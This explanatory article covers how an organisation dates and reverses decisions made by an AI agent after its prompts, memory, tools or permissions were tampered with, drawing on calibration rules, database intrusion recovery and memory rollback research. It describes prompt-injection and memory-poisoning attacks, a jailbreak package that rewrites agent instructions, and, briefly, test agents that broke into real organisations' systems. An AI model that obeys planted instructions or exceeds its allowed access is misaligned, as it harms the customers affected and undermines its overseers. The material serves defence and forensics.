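# Unwinding decisions made by an AI agent after its configuration was compromised

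## What is a compromised agent configuration, and why does repair leave the decisions behind?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions or make decisions, with little or no human approval of each one. An insurer can use one to decide claims, and an employer can use one to screen applicants. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. By itself, the model has no information about a particular insurer's rules and no access to its files, so staff supply written instructions, stored notes, documents and connections to other software. These make up the agent's configuration, and anyone who can change it can change the agent's decisions without changing the model.

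A compromise is an unauthorised change to the configuration that can alter the agent's behaviour. It may go unnoticed for months, because a tampered agent keeps working and most of its decisions may still be right. Restoring the clean configuration is often quick, but it doesn't reverse the decisions the agent has already made. A claim that the agent refused in March is still refused in October, even if the configuration has been repaired by then. The organisation has to work out when the tampering began and which decisions it could have affected. It then has to choose between checking those decisions one at a time and treating the whole batch as suspect, and correct the wrong ones. Very few organisations have had to do this publicly for an AI agent, so most of the useful experience comes from similar older cases, such as criminal convictions that rested on falsified laboratory tests, product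 recalls, and benefit systems that miscalculated what people owed.

### The parts of a configuration

Public bodies list slightly different components for an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *Elements of Agentic Systems*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), lists only the model, tools, instructions and memory. For anyone who has to undo decisions, the important distinction is between the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes) and everything outside them that steers the agent. Seven things outside the weights do this, and a claims agent would normally have all of them.

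| Part | What it is | In a claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing text that the model receives ahead of every case | "Pay small claims if the photographs match the description" |
| Instruction files | Further written guidance for particular jobs | The procedure for water damage |
| Stored memory | Notes that the agent keeps from earlier work and reads again later | "This garage has overcharged before" |
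| Reference documents | Material that the agent looks things up in | Policy wordings, price lists for repairs |
| Tool definitions | Descriptions and settings of the software that the agent can operate | The payment system, a fraud database |
| Permissions | Limits on what the agent may do alone | A person must approve large payments |
| Model version | Which model, from which supplier, does the work | The supplier's spring update |

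Most of an agent's configuration is plain text or simple settings, so it is easy to maintain but also easy to tamper with. The American non-profit MITRE keeps a catalogue of attack techniques, and its entry *AI Agent Configuration* lists system prompts, tool settings, deployment settings, and skills and workflows among the files that attackers look for. A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts for a particular task, so it belongs with the instruction files.

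The effect of tampering depends on which part of the configuration is changed. A planted line in the system prompt gives the agent a wrong rule, while a doctored price list makes it apply the right rule to a wrong figure. Tampering with tools is subtler. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers changes to a tool's description or its output, and an agent that queries a doctored fraud database will reason sensibly from a false answer. Loosening a permission can remove the human check that would have caught the error. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* includes attacks that switch off settings requiring human oversight. An investigator who checks only the system prompt leaves the other six parts of the configuration unexamined.

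### Lasting changes and one-off messages

The best-known attack on language models is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In its simplest form, it affects only one reply. For example, if a claimant hides a line in a repair invoice telling the agent to approve the claim, and the agent does, only that decision is affected. The invoice stays in the claim's file, where an auditor can find the hidden line.

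A change to the configuration can affect every later case without leaving any sign in the individual files. The claimant's documents are genuine and the agent's stated reasons read well, so the auditor of a single claim would have no reason to look for the cause of the refusal in the configuration. MITRE points out that such a change also persists beyond any single agent and affects all the agents that share the configuration.

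Some cases fall in between. MITRE's *Thread* describes malicious instructions that stay in force for the rest of one conversation, which may run over several sessions. MITRE's *Memory* describes planted notes that carry over into later conversations. A one-off message can also cause a lasting change if it gets the agent to save a note.

In an account of how it protects the memory of its Copilot assistant, Microsoft explains that memory lets an attacker stage an attack over time instead of having to succeed in a single prompt. In its hypothetical example, a user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Days later, an ordinary message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant updates its memory, and from then on the attacker receives every change to the user's schedule. The document and the altered memory have different dates,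 and the first harmful act could come later than both. An investigator will badly want a version history, a dated record of each change to each part of the configuration.

### What has happened so far

The most discussed case of 2026 involves no known tampering. Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, provides chat and document search for more than 43,000 employees. It is only loosely an agent, because it advises people more than it acts for them, but it has a system prompt and reference documents like any other. On 28 February 2026, an autonomous hacking agent belonging to the security company CodeWall found a flaw in Lilli and, within two hours, had read and write access to the whole production database. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March, reported that this database held Lilli's system prompts as well as its chat messages. An attacker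 with that access could have rewritten the prompts silently, with no new software release to attract attention.

CodeWall counted 95 configurations, including prompts and model settings, across 12 model types. Some later accounts, including Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), describe these as 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall does not report rewriting any of them, and no evidence has emerged that anyone else did. The company also sells the kind of test it ran. In The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian accepts that the flaw was probably serious but argues that CodeWall overstated what it had demonstrated. The AI Incident Database, a register of AI failures, similarly treats the reported break-in as a real incident in *Incident 1412* but marks CodeWall's details as allegations.

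McKinsey closed the flaw on 2 March, the day after CodeWall's warning. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) said that an investigation, with outside forensic help, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed confidential client data. Like most breach notices, the statement dealt with who may have read the data. It did not mention the prompts. Wharton wants companies to ask after every AI incident whether anyone changed the advice that users received, and whether old outputs need to be validated again. Revalidating Lilli's outputs could have been an enormous task because, by CodeWall's figures, the platform had been running for over two years and handled more than 500,000 requests a month. CodeWall adds that prompts rarely have a version history, and a firm without one would struggle to show that its prompts had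 not changed.

In a demonstration, Cisco's researchers changed the behaviour of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which keeps notes for itself in memory files. In the version they tested, the first 200 lines of those files went straight into the system prompt, so the model gave them the same authority as its basic instructions. The researchers overwrote the notes through a software installation that the user had approved. They first added a harmless instruction to open every reply with a set phrase, and the agent complied every time. Then they planted bad security advice and asked where to keep a secret access key. The agent recommended putting it directly into the source code and gave no warning.

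The change lasted across projects, sessions and restarts of the computer. It also survived an attempt to switch off automatic memory, because the attack turned the feature back on at each launch. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it treats the user of the machine as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. Cisco reported no victims, but the experiment showed that one routine installation could slant an agent's advice indefinitely.

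Companies have been trying something similar outside the laboratory, as advertising. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described "Summarize with AI" buttons on business websites that carried a hidden request for the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The researchers examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 legitimate companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services.

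These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not say how many assistants stored the notes or how long the notes lasted. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours no longer worked when researchers tried to reproduce them. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a poisoned recommendation is invented. The intent is well documented, but the effect on actual purchases is unknown.

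Haiou is a free package for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, that people install on purpose to remove the model's safety limits. On 3 November 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed in *Prompt Adware* (2026) that the package also rewrites the agent's global instructions, so that a greeting such as "hello" brings up an advertisement for a service that relays requests to AI models. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026), the package had been on the code-sharing site GitHub since 10 July, nearly four months. By then it had 403 stars, which work as bookmarks, and 77 copies, but neither number measures how many people ran it.

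In *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, Check Point malware analyst Pedro Drimel (2026) reports that the company saw no theft of corporate information and does not know the advertised service to be malicious. In Check Point's tests, Claude Code recognised the attempted injection and declined to follow it. Drimel worries that the same mechanism could bias technical advice. Users would be less likely to notice this than an advertisement in reply to "hello", because a slightly slanted recommendation looks like any other.

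The clearest example of a tampered prompt that demonstrably altered a live system's output dates from 14 May 2025, when somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt behind Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts and that the company had since reversed it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* adds that the talk stopped within a few hours and that someone also deleted many of the replies Grok had already posted, which correcting the prompt could not do.

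No organisation appears to have publicly unwound months of decisions by an agent with a compromised configuration. Companies have shown that they can search old AI activity on a large scale. McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic went back through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. That was a look-back review, an organised re-examination of past activity after a fault comes to light, but it involved no tampering and no customers' decisions to reverse. The lack of a public example is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a company that quietly repaid a few hundred customers would have little reason to publicise it, and some tampering has presumably gone undiscovered.

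### What a restored configuration leaves in place

A configuration affects a decision only while the agent is making it. The agent then records the result elsewhere, such as in the claims system, a bank's ledger or a letter to the customer, and repairing the configuration doesn't change those records. Restoring the clean version therefore protects future claimants but leaves past decisions in place. Similarly, tens of thousands of Massachusetts drug convictions still stood after a dishonest chemist left, until the courts dealt with them.

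The insurer can reopen a refused claim and pay it, but this doesn't undo what the claimant went through in the meantime. Some claimants will have borrowed money for the repair, gone without a car, or let the deadline for an appeal pass because the letter seemed final. The insurer can't rely on complaints to find them, because people often accept a plausible refusal and have no way of knowing that the agent was working from altered instructions.

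Wrongful payments pose the opposite problem. The money is in someone else's account, and deleting the entry in the insurer's books will not bring it back. Perhaps an innocent garage received it and has already spent it. The insurer can take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one it cannot erase. A refund is the usual example, and a demand for repayment is another.

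The agent's decisions also remain in the organisation's records. A refusal on a customer's file can raise next year's premium or count against the customer in a later fraud check. If the agent uses past cases as examples, the refusals it made while compromised can keep influencing it after engineers have corrected all its instructions. If the organisation repairs the configuration but not the data, the old pattern may return.

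An agent cannot reverse some of its actions. In August, ASD (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Nobody had tampered with that assistant, but a wrongly refused claimant would be in the same position as that customer, dependent on a person noticing and stepping in. The joint guidance on agents, as quoted by the AI company TinyFish, advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. This advice is sensible before deployment but of limited help to a company whose agent has already made months of doubtful decisions.

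### An invented insurer

Suppose an insurer's agent decides 300 claims a day. An engineer finds an unauthorised change in its configuration and removes it the same day. The insurer can last confirm that the configuration was clean 200 days earlier, a point called the last known good. The exposure window runs from the last known good to the confirmed removal of the tampering. The change could have been made at any time in that window, so the insurer has to treat every day in the window as suspect until it finds better records. At 300 claims a day, that makes 60,000 candidate decisions, meaning decisions that the tampering may have affected.

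The change was a hidden instruction to refuse some of the claims that name a repair firm outside one network. Of the 60,000 claims, 3,000 name such a firm, and the agent wrongly refused 1,200 of those. These 1,200 are the altered decisions, the ones that would have come out differently under the clean configuration. The agent decided the other 1,800 claims in that group, and the 57,000 that name no outside firm, as it would have anyway. Altered decisions are 2% of all the claims, but 40% of the claims the instruction targeted.

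On the morning of the discovery, the insurer has only one of these figures, the 60,000. Even if its engineers can read the planted text, they cannot tell from it how long it had been in that form, whether an earlier version had a different target, or how often the agent acted on it. The 1,200 claimants know even less, because each has a refusal letter that looks just like the letters sent to people whose claims were bad.

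## When did the tampering begin, and what records can show it?

The invented insurer's 200-day exposure window starts when someone last confirmed that the configuration was clean, but the tampering may have begun only three weeks ago. At 300 claims a day, each extra 30 days in the window adds 9,000 decisions to review. If the insurer wrongly leaves out 30 days in which the hidden instruction was active, about 180 altered decisions will go uncorrected.

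### The rule for faulty instruments

Laboratories and factories have long had the same problem with measuring instruments, which can drift without anyone noticing. A technician who tests a voltmeter once a year and finds that it reads too high can't tell from the test when the error began. The usual rule is to treat every measurement since the last good check as suspect until someone has evaluated it.

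Under the corrective-action rule in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, an American medical laboratory whose control samples fail must evaluate all patient results from that run and "since the last acceptable test run". The US Department of Energy's standard for test equipment, DOE (1993), applies the rule even when staff only suspect a fault.

The international standards leave more to judgement. ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing and calibration laboratories, calls for "an impact analysis on previous results", according to *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Section 7.10 "Nonconforming Work"*, which Kramer (2021) wrote for an accreditation body. The 2015 edition of ISO 9001, a general quality management standard, requires organisations to determine whether a faulty instrument has affected the validity of earlier results. ISO (2026) updated that edition in September. Auditor Training Online illustrates the clause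 with a meter that passes its test one July and fails the next. The error could be one to twelve months old, so the business has to work out what it measured with the meter over the whole period.

Checks between calibrations shorten the suspect period. In an example from In Compliance Magazine's *As-Found*, a factory calibrates a voltmeter once a year but also tests it every quarter against a precise voltage source. If the last quarterly test was good and the factory kept the data, only three months of measurements are in doubt instead of twelve. When an instrument has stopped working altogether, DOE also accepts a known time and cause of failure as grounds for trusting its earlier readings.

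An insurer could copy the quarterly test by running a fixed set of invented claims through the live agent every morning and keeping the answers. Medical laboratories similarly run control samples on each day of testing, and must handle them the same way as patients' specimens. But the test claims would have to resemble those the tampering targets. If none named an outside repair firm, the agent would pass every morning while still refusing genuine claims that did.

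An intruder can restore the clean prompt before an audit and alter it again afterwards, whereas a voltmeter doesn't drift back into tolerance because an inspection is due. Passing one check is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a voltmeter, especially if the intruder could have known when the check was coming.

The check also has to cover the whole configuration. If engineers confirmed the system prompt in May but last examined the stored memory in March, the agent's last known good date is the one in March. The insurer can use the May date only for tampering it has traced to the prompt.

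### Records that can date the change

The best evidence is a hashed and signed version of the configuration. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single word of the file produces a different string. If the software records with every decision the hash of the configuration it used, an investigator can find the first decision made under the altered text, which marks the start of the affected period.

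A digital signature adds proof that the holder of a secret key approved the version. An intruder with the write access that CodeWall had at McKinsey could replace both a prompt and its stored hash, but could not sign the new version without the key. A valid signature doesn't prove that the text was harmless, since a dishonest employee may hold the key.

The next record to check is the change log, which lists who changed what and when, ideally with the text before and after. People can bypass it, as xAI said somebody did with the review process for Grok's prompt, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing changed. Dates can also mislead. In Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, the author of a change can set its date by hand. A log is more trustworthy if it sits on a separate system where the people who edit the configuration can't alter it.

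Backups date the change less precisely, but they are often useful. An investigator can compare the saved copies to find the last clean one and the first altered one, and the change happened between those two. At 300 claims a day, that gap covers 300 claims with nightly backups, 2,100 with weekly ones and 9,000 with monthly ones.

With 200 nightly backups, an investigator who keeps halving the range can find the change in about eight comparisons. This works only if the tampering stayed in place once it began. Comparing all 200 backups by computer is safer, and it takes little time because most of the files are text. The investigator must also check what the backups contain. Many agents keep their memory in a different database from their prompts, and some settings exist only on a supplier's servers.

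Access logs are weaker because they usually record that an account opened or wrote to a file, but not the new text. A strange login on 3 May doesn't prove that the prompt changed that day, because the change may come later, as in Microsoft's example of the planted document. If the log is complete back to the last known good configuration, the window can reasonably start at the first unexplained access. If the log has gaps, the insurer should keep the earlier date.

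### A shift in the agent's own decisions

If no other record shows when the tampering began, the agent's decisions may still show a change. Change-point detection is a family of statistical methods for finding when the pattern in a series of numbers changes. One of the simplest methods keeps a running total of how far each number is above or below the series average.

Suppose that a small agent decides 100 claims a week and that its refusals over ten weeks average 25.

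| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 19 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 21 | 31 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 29 |
| Difference from 25 | −6 | −3 | −5 | −7 | −4 | +6 | +3 | +5 | +7 | +4 |
| Running total | −6 | −9 | −14 | −21 | −25 | −19 | −16 | −11 | −4 | 0 |

The total falls while refusals are below average and climbs when they are above it. It starts climbing after week 5, so the best estimate is that something changed between weeks 5 and 6, when average weekly refusals rose from 20 to 30. To see whether chance could explain the pattern, an analyst can shuffle the ten numbers and repeat the sum. Only 1 in 126 of the possible orders moves the total 25 or more from zero.

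The insurer's case is much harder. If its agent would normally refuse a fifth of all claims, or 60 a day, and the hidden instruction adds six more, nobody would notice the increase on any particular day, because chance alone typically moves the daily count by about seven. Over 30 days the extra refusals add up to 180, while chance typically moves the total by about 38. The increase would then stand out if nothing else had changed, but a storm, a new policy wording or a routine model update could easily move the refusal rate by the same two percentage points.

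A more patient attacker could tamper with the agent without noticeably changing the number of refusals. An instruction that made the agent wrongly refuse one claim a day would add 30 refusals in a month, less than the ordinary variation. Tampering that takes effect only after a rare trigger might add none for weeks.

About 15 claims a day name an outside repair firm. The agent would normally refuse three of them, but with the tampering it refuses nine, and a chart of those claims alone would show the jump within days. To choose that group, however, the insurer would already have to know which claims the tampered instruction targeted, and an earlier version of the instruction may have targeted different ones.

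When a fault has only a small effect at first, it can be hard to tell when it began. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug at Anthropic that was introduced on 5 August 2025 and initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one of the company's models. A change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. An analyst who could judge only by the quality of the answers might well have dated the bug to the end of the month, more than three weeks late. Two more bugs, which began on 25 and 26 August, made the diagnosis even harder.

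For these reasons the insurer should use output data to lengthen the window but not to shorten it. A sudden rise in refusals before the supposed start is a good reason to look further back, but the insurer should not clear decisions just because the refusal rate was steady when they were made.

### When no record fixes the date

If the evidence doesn't show when the tampering began, the review period starts when the organisation last confirmed that the configuration was clean. If it never did, the period has to start on the day the agent went live, because any later date would be a guess.

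The insurer can still divide the window. Suppose the oldest backup to contain the hidden instruction is 80 days old, and no copies survive from the 120 days before it. The agent was tampered with for some or all of the last 80 days, which hold 24,000 decisions, so reviewers should begin there. The 36,000 decisions from the earlier 120 days may also be affected. If reviewers find that wrongful refusals of the same kind were already common at the start of the 80 days, the tampering probably began earlier. Massachusetts courts faced a similar choice when they set date ranges for convictions tainted by laboratory misconduct.

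Whoever dates the tampering will be tempted to choose a late date. In Compliance Magazine warns engineers about wanting to conclude that no products were at risk because the alternative is so much work. An insurer's managers will feel the same pressure, since they would have to pay for the review and for any mistakes it found. Somebody outside the team that ran the agent should set the date and write down the evidence for it.

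First estimates of scope also tend to grow. *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both companies acknowledged that incidents involving their agents had gone further than they first reported. Anthropic's review of about 141,000 test runs found three incidents but missed a separate batch containing a fourth, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In mid-September, one person briefed on the matter put OpenAI's total at about two dozen. *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026), published by Reuters, reported that the total was still rising as staff searched internal logs, a review that OpenAI expected to take months.

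An early count is much more useful if it comes with the period and records it covers. The office of US Representative Casar had to ask Anthropic which period, models and types of test its first review included. The insurer could avoid such questions by saying, for example, that it has searched the last 80 days of prompt backups but not yet the stored memory.

### What a provenance record must hold

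Most of this investigation would be unnecessary if the insurer had kept a provenance record, a log of what each decision drew on. Calibration laboratories keep a similar record on paper. DOE recommends a usage record for each instrument, listing the date, the item tested, its serial number and the procedure. Staff start a new sheet after every calibration, so when an instrument fails a check, the current sheet lists everything it tested since the last good one. Without such a list, investigators may be unable to go further. *In Compliance Magazine* describes a plant where 50 identical instruments move around freely and nobody can tell which products a faulty one measured.

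*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of information that investigators need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent uses. Ezell and colleagues include the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act, because they want to explain why an agent caused harm. They point out that public incident databases usually lack this material because it is sensitive, and they want developers and the organisations that use agents to keep it for investigators.

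Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, considers agents that revise their own prompts, memories and tools. Lonkar suggests testing each proposed update against a fixed, versioned reference before it becomes permanent, and keeping logs that nobody can alter afterwards. The paper includes mathematics and a simulation but no trial on a working agent. Tampering with such agents would be harder to date, because a malicious change would be one of many. Their records should therefore include who or what proposed each change and who approved it.

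Reversing decisions requires more detailed records than explaining a single incident, because reviewers may have to reconstruct thousands of ordinary cases. They would need the following recorded for every decision.

| Item | What to keep | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Case number, date and time, which agent decided | Place the decision inside or outside the window |
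| Configuration | Hash of each part, exact model version, and a stored copy of every version | Find all decisions made under an altered version |
| Inputs | The claim and its documents as the agent received them | Run the case again |
| Memory and reference material | The notes and passages that the agent read, with their dates | Trace a planted note to the decisions it reached |
| Tools | Each request the agent made and each answer it got | Spot a doctored database |
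| Output | The decision, the reasons given and any chain of thought | Compare the result with a clean one |
| Human part | Who approved or changed the decision, and when | See whether a person judged the case independently |

The insurer needs to be able to search this record by decision and by configuration. When someone complains about a refusal, the insurer has to find the configuration that was in force at the time. When it discovers tampering, it has to find every decision made under the altered configuration. A hash of the configuration is of limited use without a stored copy of the text, because it shows that the text changed but not what changed.

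A full record also contains a lot of personal information, including medical details and photographs of people's homes. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge the tension between thorough investigation and privacy. One compromise is to delete the bulky and sensitive material sooner and keep the list of case numbers, dates and hashes longer, since the list takes up little space and reveals much less about anyone.

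### How long the law requires logs to last

The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 19 covers the provider, usually the company that built the system, and Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Each is responsible only for logs under its control, and other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period.

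Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, the invented insurer would probably not be covered, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims for repairs.

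Six months is short for this purpose. The fourth incident that Anthropic found dated from January 2026 and came to light in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would already have lost the relevant ones. Most of the 19 incidents that OpenAI had listed by 16 October took place in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Both are leading AI companies and were examining their own systems, so an insurer with a smaller technical staff could easily take longer.

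If the insurer kept logs for exactly six months, or about 183 days, it would have none for the first 17 days of its 200-day window, when the agent made 5,100 of the candidate decisions. The window still starts on the same day, because the agent may have been compromised during those 17 days even if no log survives. The insurer can still identify the customers from the refusals, letters and payments in its claims system. But it will struggle to establish which instructions the agent was following or which notes it had read, unless a supplier or an old backup has another copy of the logs.

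The gap also grows during the investigation, because automatic deletion removes another day's records every night. The insurer should suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects tampering. If it waits 30 days for confirmation, it will lose the logs of another 9,000 decisions.

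## Which decisions and stored data did the tampering reach?

An exposure window selects decisions by date, so it can include some that the tampering didn't affect, because an agent doesn't use every part of its configuration in every case. If somebody doctored only the price list for roof repairs, the insurer can leave out every car claim, whatever its date. The window can also miss affected decisions, because an agent that saved a false note while the hidden instruction was in place may keep reading that note long after engineers have removed the instruction.

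Dependency tracing sorts decisions by their inputs. The investigator starts from the tampered item, finds everything that used it, then everything that used those things, and continues until nothing new turns up. Database researchers applied the idea to much the same problem more than twenty years ago.

### Tracing damage through a database

A database transaction is a group of reads and changes that the software carries out as a unit, such as a transfer between two accounts. Once a transaction commits, the database treats it as permanent. *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu, 2002) covers the case where an intruder's false transactions have already committed. Restoring last week's backup would remove them, but it would also erase a week of legitimate work. Removing only the false transactions isn't enough, because legitimate ones may have used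 the false figures.

Suppose an intruder raises the balance of account X from £100 to £10,000. A lending program reads that balance and pays a £5,000 loan into account Y, and the customer then pays a bill out of Y. The bank also adds interest to account Z, which has no connection with the other two. One transaction depends on another if it reads a value that the other wrote. The loan depends on the false balance and the bill payment depends on the loan, so the bank has to undo all three, but it can keep the interest payment.

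Links like these form a dependency graph. Each item is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if B used A. An item is reachable from the tampered one if a chain of arrows leads to it. The bill payment is reachable in two steps, although it never used the false balance directly. The interest payment is not reachable, even if it came last.

Reachability shows only that the damage could have spread. An arrow records that one item used another, but not whether it affected the result. The bank might have lent the £5,000 anyway because of the customer's salary. Somebody still has to work out which of the traced decisions were altered.

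### Re-running only the affected work

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) extended the approach from databases to whole computers. Its system, RETRO, logs which programs on a Linux machine read and wrote which files. After a break-in, the administrator identifies the intruder's first action. RETRO restores the files that this action changed, skips the action, and reruns any legitimate program that had used those files. If a program now behaves differently, RETRO repeats the process for whatever had used its output.

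RETRO saves a great deal of work by not rerunning programs whose inputs are the same after the repair. Suppose the intruder added an account to the computer's password file, and a user called Alice logged in later. The login program read that file but needed only Alice's line, which the intruder had not touched, so RETRO doesn't have to repeat the login. Taser, an older system, followed the links between programs and files without comparing the contents and, according to Kim and colleagues, wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files.

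In six of ten test attacks, RETRO repaired the machine without human help. In two others, the user had to confirm that a conflicting login belonged to the attacker, and in the last two the user had to redo some operations by hand. Logging slowed the machine by 35% to 127%, depending on the work, and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of records a day. RETRO can't undo an intrusion after the machine has deleted the relevant logs, and an insurer that keeps its logs for six months has the same problem.

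A year later, *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, by Chandra, Kim and colleagues, described WARP, a system for websites that starts from the repair instead of the attack. The administrator supplies the corrected code or setting, and WARP re-runs the past requests that the correction could have affected to work out what would have happened if it had been in place all along. Requests that run exactly as before had nothing to do with the fault, but if a request runs differently, WARP corrects its results and then follows their consequences through the rest of the site.

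WARP also handles configuration mistakes, such as giving the wrong person access to a page. This makes it the closest of the older systems to the insurer's problem, since the insurer knows the clean configuration but not which decisions went wrong. In tests on a wiki, WARP recovered fully from six attacks, and running it reduced the site's capacity by about a quarter.

Software can produce a different result on a second run for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as a newly generated random key. WARP reduces this problem by recording such values during the first run and reusing them in the second, but Chandra and colleagues warn that some unrelated changes may still appear. The problem is worse with a language model, which can give two different answers to the same claim without any tampering.

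### A false note in the insurer's memory

Suppose on day 150 of the window, the hidden instruction leads the agent to refuse a claim that names Hartley Motors, an outside repair firm. The agent says it refused because the invoice was inflated, and it saves a note about the firm. On day 200, engineers remove the instruction but overlook the note. The agent keeps working, and its log shows the following.

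| Item | Day | What it drew on |
|---|---|---|
| Note 1: "Hartley Motors inflates invoices" | 150 | The refusal under the hidden instruction |
| Claim A, refused | 205 | Note 1; policy record showing that cover was in force |
| Claim B, refused | 210 | Note 1; policy record showing that the policy had lapsed |
| Note 2: "Garages to watch: Hartley Motors" | 215 | Note 1 |
| Claim C, refused | 225 | Note 2; policy record showing that cover was in force |
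| Claim D, paid | 226 | Policy record; price list |

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a five-step method for repairing this kind of damage, called dependency-guided rollback repair. The software first builds the dependency graph, drawing its arrows from identifiers that the agent logged at the time. These show which notes the agent read, which tools it called and what it saved afterwards. The software doesn't guess at links from the wording.

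It then traces forward from the false note, Note 1. Claims A and B and Note 2 are one step away, and Claim C is two steps away, through Note 2. A search for decisions based directly on Note 1 would have missed Claim C. Claim D is not reachable, because coming after the false note does not count as a link. If the log shows which step wrote the false note, the trace starts from that step.

The third step is to check for independent support, which is untainted evidence that justifies a decision by itself. The refusal of Claim B stands because the customer's policy had lapsed, so the insurer would have refused it whatever it thought of Hartley Motors. The decisions on Claims A and C have no such support. Evidence counts only if it lies outside the reachable set, so Note 2 can't support a refusal based on Note 1.

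An item needs repair if it is reachable from the false note and has no independent support. Both notes and Claims A, B and C are reachable from it, but only Claim B has independent support. The two notes and the refusals of Claims A and C therefore need repair.

The software next draws up a plan. It deletes the false note and quarantines notes that repeat its false facts, so that auditors can still read them but the agent can't. It marks the unsupported conclusions as invalid and identifies the steps needed for the corrected answer. Finally, it re-runs those steps in their original order with the cleaned memory, reusing earlier work that is still sound and repeating any doubtful lookups the steps relied on.

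Claims A and C are candidate decisions even though the exposure window closed on day 200. If somebody finds Note 1 on day 230, the agent will have decided another 9,000 claims since the repair. The insurer can pick out the few that used either note if it has a log of the notes behind each decision; otherwise it would have to treat all 9,000 as candidates.

### When does evidence count as support?

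The check that Wang and colleagues built is looser than the one in the insurer's example. It keeps a step that has at least one untainted source, without testing whether that source supports the whole conclusion. In their example, a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget survives if it cites one sound source, even if that source supports only the destination. The check also treats a note as sound if nobody has identified it as faulty, even if nobody has verified it.

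This loose rule would work badly for claims. Before refusing Claim A, the agent looked up the customer's policy and found that cover was in force. The lookup is untainted, so the rule would count the refusal as supported, even though active cover is a reason to pay. A claims agent presumably checks the policy in almost every case, so the rule could leave almost every wrongful refusal in place.

The insurer needs a stricter test, which is to set aside everything tainted and check whether the remaining evidence would justify the refusal. A simple program can do this when the refusal was for a lapsed policy. If the dispute is over whether photographs match the damage, a person or another model has to judge, which is slower and may introduce new errors.

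The method also corrects only the last answer in a session and leaves earlier affected answers unchanged. This suits a personal assistant better than an insurer, since a user who asked about a flight mainly wants the right flight now, but the insurer's earlier answers are refusals that customers have already received. The insurer could use the method's first three steps to list the affected claims, then repair each one separately. The method cannot reverse a payment or recall a letter, so those would still need compensating actions.

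### How well did the repair work?

Wang and colleagues tested their method on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They put at least one faulty memory into each case and kept only cases where the fault changed the final answer and had some further effect. A repair succeeded if the new answer contained all the expected facts and none of the false ones. They then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again to see whether the fault came back.

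The strongest competitor was a language model that read a summary of the failed session and planned the repair itself.

| Repair method | Correct after repair | Fault came back, among corrected cases | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing, then re-running selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.70 |
| Repair planned by a language model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.80 |
| Tracing, then re-running every step that can be re-run | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.01 |
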